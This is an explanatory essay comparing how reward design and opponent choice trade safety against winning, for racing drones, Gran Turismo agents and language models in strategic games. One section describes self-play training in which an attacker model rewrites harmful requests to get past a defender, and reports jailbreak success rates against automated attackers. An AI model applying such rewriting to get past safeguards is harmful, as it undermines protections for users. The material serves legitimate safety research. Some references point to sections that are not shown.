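Racing agents can learn to avoid collisions if their designers subtract points for crashes and train them against varied rivals, without a safety filter or a violation budget. An agent trained this way will still risk a crash when the expected gain in speed or position outweighs the expected penalty. How much avoiding collisions reduces its competitive performance depends partly on how the organisers score the race.

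### What a crash costs a racing drone

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained small drones in simulation to race three laps of a 75-metre circuit with seven gates. Up to four drones flew at once in training. The reward included penalties for collisions and for flying too close to a rival. Geles and colleagues write that the drones learned to fly safely "without explicit safety constraints", which is true in the strict sense that no rule capped the crash rate and no filter replaced unsafe actions.

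Each drone chooses an action 50 times a second. Its reward at each step is

progress − rotation penalty − proximity penalty + ranking bonus

Progress is the number of metres by which the drone gets closer to the next gate. In a field of four, the ranking bonus is 0.01 for the leader and falls by 0.0025 with each place. The proximity penalty applies when the nearest rival is less than 20 centimetres away. If v is the drone's speed in metres per second and d is the distance to the rival in metres, the penalty is

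(0.01v + 1) · exp(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1)

The simulator counts a distance of 10 centimetres as a collision. A drone that collides with another drone loses a further 0.01v + 1 points, and the collision ends the episode nine times out of ten. Hitting a wall or a gate always ends it.

A lap takes about 5 seconds, so the average speed is about 15 metres per second and the drone earns about 0.3 points of progress per step. The proximity penalty is only about 0.03 at 15 centimetres from a rival, but it rises to 1.15 at 10 centimetres, the same as the collision penalty. The drone earns 1.15 points of progress in less than a tenth of a second.

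A crash also ends the episode, which loses the drone more reward than the collision penalty does. Training discounts future rewards by 1.5 per cent per step, so the progress a drone can expect from continued flight is worth about 20 points, and a crash forfeits all of it. The collision penalty is therefore only about 5 per cent of the total loss from a crash.

By the same calculation, moving up one place is worth about 0.17 points. Risking a crash just to gain a place would be worthwhile only if the drone had more than a 99 per cent chance of success. If passing the rival also let it fly 5 per cent faster, a chance of about 95 per cent would be enough. These figures are rough because they ignore the end of the race, but they show that the reward strongly favours staying in the air over winning.

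Geles and colleagues also varied the coefficient 0.01 in the two penalty formulas. Higher values made the drones safer but slower. At 0.01, the drones passed through more than 89 per cent of the gates in races between four identical copies. The experiment changed only the speed-dependent part of the penalty, which is about 13 per cent of the total at 15 metres per second, so it does not show how the drones would fly with no penalty.

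### Training against varied opponents

Geles and colleagues compared five PPO-based training methods. They ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races, with line-ups drawn from 20 policies, four per method.

| Training method | Rivals during training | Average lap (s) | Safety in mixed races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None | 4.93 | Failed to finish most races |
| Independent PPO | Three others learning at the same time | 5.02 | Safer, but fragile against unfamiliar rivals |
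| Fictitious self-play | Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 | About 80% race completion |
| League play | Earlier versions and a fixed pool | 4.96 | Highest race completion |
| League play, simpler network | Same as league play | Not stated | Hit gates more often than rivals |

In league play, the learner faces its own earlier versions 75 per cent of the time, with more recent versions more likely to appear. Otherwise its rivals come from a pool of 20 fixed policies. Four are single-agent policies, which fly as fast as possible and ignore their rivals, and the other 16 come from independent PPO runs at various stages of training. The simpler network in the last row lacks a component that lets the drone handle any number of rivals, listed in any order.

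Drones trained with league play were on average 0.03 seconds (0.6 per cent) slower per lap than the single-agent drones, which puts them about 1.4 metres behind after three laps. The comparison is slightly uneven, because only completed laps have a time and the single-agent drones often crashed before completing one.

Drones trained by league play were both faster and safer than those trained by fictitious self-play. A better choice of training opponents improved both, so the self-play drones' slower laps were not necessary for safety. The test somewhat favoured league play, because the line-ups included single-agent and independent PPO policies, the same kinds of rival as in its training pool. Drones trained by fictitious self-play had never raced against either kind before the test.

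A second test raced each policy against identical copies of itself, with between one and eight drones on the track. Averaged over all field sizes, single-agent policies crashed 77.99 per cent of the time and league-play policies 23.30 per cent, a reduction of 70 per cent. The test is especially hard on single-agent policies, because identical drones that do not react to each other try to fly the same line. In four-drone races, single-agent policies had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate.

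When four copies of the same agent raced each other, league play and fictitious self-play both achieved about 90 per cent race completion, so league play's varied pool of opponents made little difference. The pool helped in races with eight drones, twice as many as in training, where league play achieved 56 per cent completion and fictitious self-play did worse.

Testing drones only against familiar rivals can be misleading. Drones from the same independent PPO training run avoided each other almost perfectly, because each had learned to take a different line. This arrangement failed when the partners changed. Race completion fell to about 60 per cent when Geles and colleagues raced copies of a single drone from such a run.

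None of the fixed opponents in the league had trained to make others crash. A rival that gained from causing crashes might find weaknesses that these tests missed, so 23.30 per cent is not a worst-case crash rate.

### Races against a champion

Geles and colleagues then raced the league-play policy on real drones against Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss national drone racing champion. A pilot who crashed was out of the race, and the table gives the average share of the race that each pilot completed.

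| Race | Pilot | Flights | Average share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | League-play drone | 13 | 100% |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | League-play drone | 5 | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | Schaepper | 5 | 53.33% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | League-play drones | 12 | 91.67% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Schaepper | 4 | 58.33% |

The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race. But they raced him only nine times, and in the four-way races a single result could move his average by up to 25 percentage points. The drones also received every competitor's position and velocity from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper flew by the view from an onboard camera.

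Schaepper never crashed when flying alone. He said falling behind early often forces a pilot to take riskier lines, and Geles and colleagues saw the same pattern in the flight paths. The drones kept the same safety margins whether they were leading or trailing.

Geles and colleagues present this steadiness as an advantage for machines that share space with people. The steadiness also follows from the reward, which barely rewards a trailing drone for gaining a place. Schaepper was trying to win, and for a pilot who cares only about winning, a risky line with a small chance of success is better than a safe second place. The losing robot's lunge in the ground race similarly improved its chance of winning.

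### How scoring changes the cost of safety

In the 64,000 simulated races, the single-agent policies won more races than any other method, even though they crashed most often. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that these extra wins may outweigh the crashes if only first place matters. They conclude that league play is better under any scoring system that rewards consistent finishing.

Hypothetical results for two of the drones in a four-drone race show how the ranking can reverse. The last row uses the first three values from the points scale of a 2021 Gran Turismo match and assigns no points for a crash.

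| | Reckless drone | Careful drone |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes first | 40% | 30% |
| Finishes second | 5% | 35% |
| Finishes third | 0% | 20% |
| Crashes | 55% | 15% |
| Average score, 1 point for a win only | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average score, 10, 8 and 6 points | 4.4 | 7.0 |

Caution lowers the average score by a quarter if only winning counts, but raises it by more than half on the points scale. This difference comes entirely from the scoring, since the drones fly in exactly the same way in both cases.

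If a win scores 1, any other finish scores f and a crash scores 0, the reckless drone averages 0.40 + 0.05f and the careful one averages 0.30 + 0.55f. In this example, safety reduces performance only if f is below 0.2, meaning that finishing behind the winner is worth less than a fifth of a win.

Charging for crashes has a similar effect. If only a win scores a point and each crash deducts c points, the average score is 0.30 − 0.15c for the careful drone and 0.40 − 0.55c for the other. The careful drone is better once c exceeds 0.25, so a team that spends more than a quarter of the winner's prize on repairs after each crash would do better on average with the careful drone.

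A drone's gain from flying recklessly also depends on its rivals, and is largest when they get out of the way. In a race between four identical reckless drones, each can win at most a quarter of the time on average, and Geles and colleagues' single-agent policies usually collided at the first gate.

Races with three or more drones are not two-player zero-sum games, so the results cannot show how much caution reduces performance in a duel. When two of four drones collide, both lose and the other two benefit. Even under a scoring system with a fixed total, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player any particular share, because the other players' combined choices can reduce it. Geles and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arose when researchers extended poker programs from two players to six.

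The drones' training rewards also do not add up to a fixed total. Every drone earns points for progress, and two that collide both lose their future rewards, so both benefit from avoiding contact. In a zero-sum duel, an opponent has more reason to exploit a drone's caution, and the cautious drone could lose much more than 0.6 per cent of a lap.

### Rewarding drones for beating a rival

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, made winning far more valuable. They trained two drones together and gave no reward for progress between gates. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and a bonus of 50 for completing a lap first. It loses 2 points for a crash that ends its race, 0.1 for each step in which it touches something, and a small amount for rapid rotation.

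This is not a zero-sum game either, because the trailing drone still scores, but it gives that drone a much stronger reason to gamble than Geles and colleagues' reward does. A lap has six gate passes, so leading throughout earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points, following throughout earns 30, and crashing before the first gate loses 2. Suppose the trailing drone can try a move that either puts it in the lead for the whole lap or makes it crash before the first gate. If we ignore discounting and the rotation penalty, the move raises its expected score when the chance of success is above 32/112, or about 29 per cent. Under Geles and colleagues' reward, the chance would have to be above 95 per cent.

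Pasumarti and colleagues tested the method on two tracks, with and without obstacles, against three alternatives:

- a single-agent policy rewarded for progress
- a single-agent policy trained with the new reward but no rival
- a policy trained against a rival with rewards for progress and overtaking

Each pairing flew 50 simulated races per track layout. The new method won 91.17 per cent of its races on average. Against the single-agent policy rewarded for progress, it won all 50 races on the simpler track without obstacles and 42 of 50 on the harder one.

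The drone flew faster when it had a rival to beat. On the harder track, it averaged 5.9 metres per second against a competitive rival and crossed the final gate at 8.3. After the rival crashed, it averaged 5.3 and crossed the gate at 5.4. With no rival left, it could collect the full reward for every gate and lap by finishing, so flying faster would only have added risk. Pasumarti and colleagues had not programmed this caution, which arose because the drone was rewarded for finishing first and could not finish if it crashed.

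The same reward also produced moves that endangered the rival. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced the drone behind it outward into the frame. The reward does not penalize a drone for causing another drone to crash.

In real flights, the competitive policy crashed less often than the single-agent policy rewarded for progress, although neither had crashed in the corresponding simulations. It struggled against unfamiliar opponents. On the simpler track, Pasumarti and colleagues raced it three times in real flights against the policy trained with progress and overtaking rewards, which flew erratically outside the simulator and lost to every other opponent. Both drones crashed in all three races, so each ended in a draw. The competitive policy had a clear lead in two of them before it crashed.

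That policy had trained only against a partner that was learning alongside it. Geles and colleagues' independent PPO drones trained in a similar way and also failed when their partners changed. Training against a league of varied opponents might reduce the problem, but Pasumarti and colleagues did not test this. They suggest randomising more during training and adapting during the race.

### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo

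Designers of racing agents for Gran Turismo, a PlayStation driving simulator, had already spent years adjusting how heavily they penalized collisions. The reward in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combined points for gaining ground on rivals with a collision penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed. One coefficient set the balance between aggressive overtaking and avoiding contact.

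In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) found that a single coefficient was not enough. Their agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, raced against some of the world's best players, with human stewards judging the races. The stewards tolerate light contact but penalise unsporting collisions, and the game then slows the offending car for a time. Their decisions depend on context, so the designers could not write the rule down exactly.

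Wurman and colleagues first penalised the agent according to who was to blame for a collision. The more precisely they modelled blame, the more aggressively the agent drove, and stewards and test drivers judged its driving much too aggressive. They settled on a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it, with an extra penalty for rear-end collisions that grew with the square of the difference in speed.

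On the Sarthe circuit, where cars exceed 300 kilometres per hour, the general collision penalty was too weak, but raising it made the agent very timid. Wurman and colleagues instead added a separate penalty for collisions that stewards would probably consider unsporting, such as sideswiping a rival on a straight. This discouraged the worst contact without making the agent avoid every close pass. The agent became notably more aggressive when they removed parts of the collision penalty in later tests.

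The choice of training opponents also affected how the agent drove. An agent that trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Training against copies of itself also failed, because human drivers sometimes brake slightly earlier than the agent would, and an agent used to its own precise driving runs into the back of them. Wurman and colleagues note that in Go and chess, one player's mistake doesn't get the other player penalised. To train Sophy, they used a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers, an early example of using varied opponents to improve safety.

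Four copies of Sophy raced four human players twice in 2021. Every finishing position earned points, from 10 for first to 1 for eighth, with double points at Sarthe. The humans won 86–70 in July, and Sophy won 104–52 in October. Wurman and colleagues had changed the rewards, opponents, network and training in between, so the scores do not show the effect of any one change. Even in the October race at Sarthe, Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact and the human team received one.

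The start at Sarthe is crowded, so in the official race that day Sophy used a policy chosen for its behaviour at the start, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The same drivers later ran a friendly rematch in which Sophy kept the starting policy throughout, and the results were similar. Keeping the better-behaved policy apparently reduced competitive performance very little, though this was a single race.

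### Limits on contact in later racing agents

Later work moved part of the safety requirement from the reward to the choice of which agent to keep. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, trained a Gran Turismo 7 agent that uses only the view from its own car and data from onboard sensors. It races against 19 built-in drivers and starts last.

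The reward still allows gains in position to offset the penalty for contact. If it measures distance in metres and speed in metres per second, touching a car at equal speed loses 6 points, and hitting one while travelling 10 metres per second faster loses a further 50. Gaining a metre on a nearby rival earns 3 points, so gaining two metres would offset the penalty for a touch at equal speed.

Lee and colleagues considered only versions of their agent that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion had in his worst race. They kept the one with the largest winning margin from each training run. The agent matched or beat the champion on all three tracks, but at Sarthe it spent more time in contact than he did.

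This is partly because the limit was loose, since it came from the worst of the champion's three races on each track. Lee and colleagues also point to randomness in the game, since most collisions happened at the crowded first corner. Selection can add to the problem, because a version of the agent that passes the limit by chance will tend to have more contact time when it races again. The version of Sophy that Lee and colleagues trained for comparison, which receives exact positions for nearby cars, had less contact at Sarthe. This suggests that better information can reduce collisions without a higher penalty.

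In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the reward functions for racing agents. Its only instruction was that the agents should win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. A second model compared the resulting agents, and a person gave feedback on the best one after each round.

In the final scoring, any agent that spent too long in contact with other cars or off the track counted as finishing last. The limits were the highest contact and off-track times among five Sophy agents. Like the penalty limit in the robot air hockey tournament, this rule prevents an agent from making up for unsafe driving with speed.

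| How the language model received feedback | Runs within the limits | Runs that placed better than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| From a person, with several rewards tried per round | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| From a person, with one reward tried per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| From a language model, with several rewards tried per round | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Each of the three approaches produced at least one agent that beat Sophy while staying within Sophy's own limits on contact and leaving the track, so Sophy's hand-written reward had not achieved the best possible combination of speed and safety. With human feedback, agents stayed within the limits much more reliably. Ma and colleagues think the runs without feedback placed worse on average mainly because their agents tended to exceed the limits.

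The evaluation may hide rare accidents. Ma and colleagues ran 100 races per agent but kept only the middle half by performance, which removes the worst quarter. If an agent crashed seriously in one race out of five, and those were its worst races, all of them would be discarded and the agent could still pass the safety limits.

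## Constraints on language models trained in strategic games

Raising the collision penalty changed how Gran Turismo agents drove, but adding a safety penalty to a language model's reward may change nothing, because a common training method removes any amount subtracted equally from every sample. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) describes this problem and a possible solution. Its method, SEPO, trains small language models to play games described in words.

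### Three penalties and three pools of opponents

SEPO's objective is

u − λ₁e − λ₂c − λ₃x

where u is the model's average payoff. The exploit score e measures how much more than a fair payoff adversarial opponents earn against the model. The collusion score c measures how often it joins a willing partner in harmful coordination, such as keeping auction bids low. The last term, x, is the cost to others, such as the value lost when an auction item goes to the wrong bidder. The designer sets the weights separately for each game. They stay fixed during training, so even a penalty that works as intended has the weakness of flat penalties at equilibrium, where behaviour may not change until the weight crosses a threshold.

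The payoff comes from games against a training pool of mostly cooperative opponents, the exploit score from a pool of adversaries, and the collusion score from a pool of collusive partners. Arumugam and colleagues say that no strategy should appear in two pools, because the same action would then receive conflicting signals. However, their own pools overlap. In Kuhn poker, for example, a near-equilibrium player is in both the training pool and the exploit pool.

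### Payoff and safety in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is the only zero-sum game of the five they tested. Each player antes one chip and receives one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. A player can bet one more chip, and the other can then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Collusion and costs to others do not apply, so the objective is u − 1.5e. This resembles a restricted Nash response with p = 0.4, except that two fixed adversaries replace the worst possible opponent. "Safety" here means resistance to losing chips, as with a payoff floor.

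Arumugam and colleagues trained two models with about four billion parameters each, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They first trained both models to imitate games played by scripted experts, then trained them with SEPO. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the reported payoff and exploit score.

| Model | Stage | Payoff per hand | Exploit score | Reported safety score | u − 1.5e |
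|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Original | −0.256 | 0.211 | −1.398 | −0.57 |
| Gemma | After imitation | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.931 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | SEPO, step 75 | 0.222 | 0.000 | −0.384 | 0.22 |
| Gemma | SEPO, final | 0.249 | 0.000 | −0.379 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | Original | 0.033 | 0.705 | −3.686 | −1.02 |
| Qwen | After imitation | −0.113 | 0.347 | −3.142 | −0.63 |
| Qwen | SEPO, step 75 | −0.267 | 0.000 | −1.709 | −0.27 |
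| Qwen | SEPO, final | 0.031 | 0.847 | −4.599 | −1.24 |

The reported safety scores do not match the formula. Rescaling the payoffs cannot explain the difference, because Gemma's payoff and exploit score after imitation are both zero, yet its safety score is −0.931. The payoff and exploit columns are therefore more reliable than the safety scores.

For Gemma, these columns show no trade-off. Imitation alone brought the exploit score to zero, and SEPO then raised the payoff without raising the exploit score. Qwen's exploit score reached zero at step 75, but its payoff was then 0.3 chips per hand lower than the original model's. By the end of training, the payoff had recovered, but the model was easier to exploit than before training.

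Each payoff is an average over about 360 hands, with a standard error of roughly 0.07 chips. Qwen's drop relative to the original model is therefore probably real, but the smaller drop relative to the imitation stage could be chance. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, because Arumugam and colleagues did not include a model trained in the same way on payoff alone.

A model can also have a zero exploit score without having reached equilibrium, because the exploit pool contains only the near-equilibrium player and one who always bets. Suppose a player never bluffs, bets every king, always calls with a queen and folds a jack. If the players take turns going first, this player breaks even against an exact equilibrium strategy and wins a third of a chip per hand from someone who always bets and calls. Neither adversary gains anything, but an opponent who bets only kings and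 folds everything else to a bet would win a sixth of a chip per hand from this player.

### Why a shared penalty trains nothing

SEPO uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several games from the same model and compares their rewards. It reinforces actions in samples that scored above the group's average and discourages actions in those that scored below it. The table shows three invented samples. The penalties in the third column average 2, and the last three columns show how far each sample's reward is from the group's average.

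| Sample | Payoff | Own penalty | No penalty | Shared penalty of 2 | Own penalty applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | +1 | +1 | −2 |

Subtracting 2 from every reward also lowers the average by 2, so each reward's distance from the average stays the same. GRPO then divides these distances by the group's standard deviation, which is also unchanged. The model therefore learns to play more like sample C, the most exploitable of the three, just as it would with no penalty. When each sample receives its own penalty, the model learns to avoid C.

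A larger shared penalty does not change the model's behaviour, so a Lagrangian method that raises the multiplier while violations continue would raise it indefinitely.

Arumugam and colleagues correctly explain this cancellation and propose calculating the exploit penalty separately for each sample, against a freshly drawn opponent. Their equations and algorithm listing don't do this. For each training opponent, the listing calculates a single penalty P and subtracts it from every sample's payoff in every round. It then subtracts the group's average reward for that round, which removes P.

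They also argue that normalising each round separately prevents the cancellation, because payoffs differ from round to round. But every sample within a round still has the same P. Their supporting experiment, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared normalising by round with normalising over the whole game. The exploit scores were 0.312 ± 0.011 and 0.33 ± 0.02 respectively, a difference small enough to be noise. The experiment did not compare a shared penalty with separate ones.

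Giving each sample in a group its own penalty might still not be enough. All the samples come from the same network, so if each penalty came from an additional game against an adversary, the penalties would differ only by luck, and the differences would be unrelated to the actions GRPO was about to reinforce. The model can learn from the penalty only if it applies to the moves the model made against the adversary.

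If the training code follows the listing, payoff is the only part of the objective that trains the model. The results are compatible with this across all five games, including the four that are not zero-sum (a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an auction and two negotiation games). In the main results, payoff rose above the original model's in seven of eight cases. But in an appendix covering all ten combinations of model and game, the exploit score fell in five, rose in four and stayed the same in one.

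Some improvements were large. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's exploit score fell from 5 to 1.25 while its payoff rose from 1.64 to 2.38. But learning to play better can make a model harder to exploit without any penalty. In one negotiation game, Gemma's payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93 while its exploit score rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.14.

### When safety is the payoff

A designer can also make safety the objective of the game. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers it. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering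 harmless ones. The attacker's score for these outcomes is the negative of the defender's.

The constraints in this game determine which policies count as valid. Both players must follow a set output format. The attacker must preserve the intent of the original request, so that a harmless request stays harmless, and the defender may not refuse harmless requests. Nobody can enforce such limits exactly on a neural network, so Liu and colleagues use rewards and penalties. The rewards and penalties for format and intent depend only on a player's own output, so the theory of self-play still applies, as it does with the penalty on Risky.

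Their theorem says that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every request, as judged by the reward model. It assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1 and that a refusal scores at least 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some request.
2. An attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1.
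3. A defender who refused everything would score at least 0, so the defender would gain by switching. That cannot happen at an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem also applies to the constrained game, but the proof needs fixing because the constraints rule out both policies it uses. The attacker must still be able to produce harmless requests, so it cannot send the same harmful one every time. The defender may not refuse harmless requests, so it cannot refuse everything.

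The conclusion still holds if the attacker can choose freely among requests of each kind and the defender always has a valid safe reply. If the defender answered any requests unsafely, the attacker would send those requests as often as the rules allowed, and the defender would gain by switching to the safe reply.

Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem does not prove that training will reach an equilibrium. The general guarantee for self-play applies to average strategies, whereas they deploy a single trained network. The theorem also relies on the judge, so an answer that the judge misclassifies as safe counts as safe.

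Tests show that a trained defender can be far from equilibrium. During training, the defender avoided harmful answers almost every time against its own attacker. Liu and colleagues then tested the finished models against automated attackers not used in training. Against Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the success rate of one attacker that adapts its requests fell from 21.8 per cent before the training to 10.8 per cent afterwards. The success rate of an attacker that plans over several turns of conversation, which the theorem does not cover, fell from 76 to 66 per cent.

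### What happened to general capability

The game rewards the defender for answering harmless requests but not for answering them well. To preserve answer quality, Liu and colleagues mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on answers written by the original model. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, which reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, corrected for length.

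With this fine-tuning, the scores of three Qwen models rose by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 24.7 to 21.4 per cent, and the score of a version of Llama with its safety training removed fell from 19.7 to 16.3 per cent.

The next table compares training methods on Qwen2.5-14B. "Hidden reasoning" means each player writes private reasoning before it acts. The requests in the second and third columns come from a benchmark designed to mislead a model about whether a request is harmful.

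| Training method | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Defender only, with fine-tuning | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 30.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

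Self-play with hidden reasoning but no fine-tuning was the safest method on this benchmark, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 16 points. Adding fine-tuning recovered all 16 points, but ten more harmful requests per hundred succeeded. Competition with an attacker did not cause the drop, since training only the defender lowered the score by a similar amount and self-play without hidden reasoning did not lower it.

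Leaving out hidden reasoning looks like a good compromise on this model, but on Llama 3.1 8B the version without it answered only 52.8 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 93.6 per cent for the full method.

### Winning and legal moves in chess

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures both winning and rule-keeping in a chess tournament between language models available in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games. Each model receives the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If a model proposes an illegal or wrongly formatted move, the program rejects the move without explanation and asks again, like a safety filter that leaves the player to find a replacement. A fourth failure on the same turn loses the game.

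The table gives ratings and retries for seven of the models. The lowest-rated model has a rating of 0 by definition.

| Model | Elo rating | Retries per game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | under 0.2 |
| o3 | 1009 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | usually well under 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | more than 5, often more than 10 |
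| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | more than 5, often more than 10 |

Stronger players generally broke the rules less often, although GPT-5.2 followed them at least as well as the higher-rated o3. But an illegal move in this tournament could never help a player, so the results, like those of the robot race, provide little evidence of how much obeying the rules reduces competitive performance.

Most violations seem to have been mistakes. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the retries came in the first half, when models can rely on memorised openings. A common error was to leave the king in check. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that the number of retries varied considerably for the same model and was closely related to the opponent's strength.
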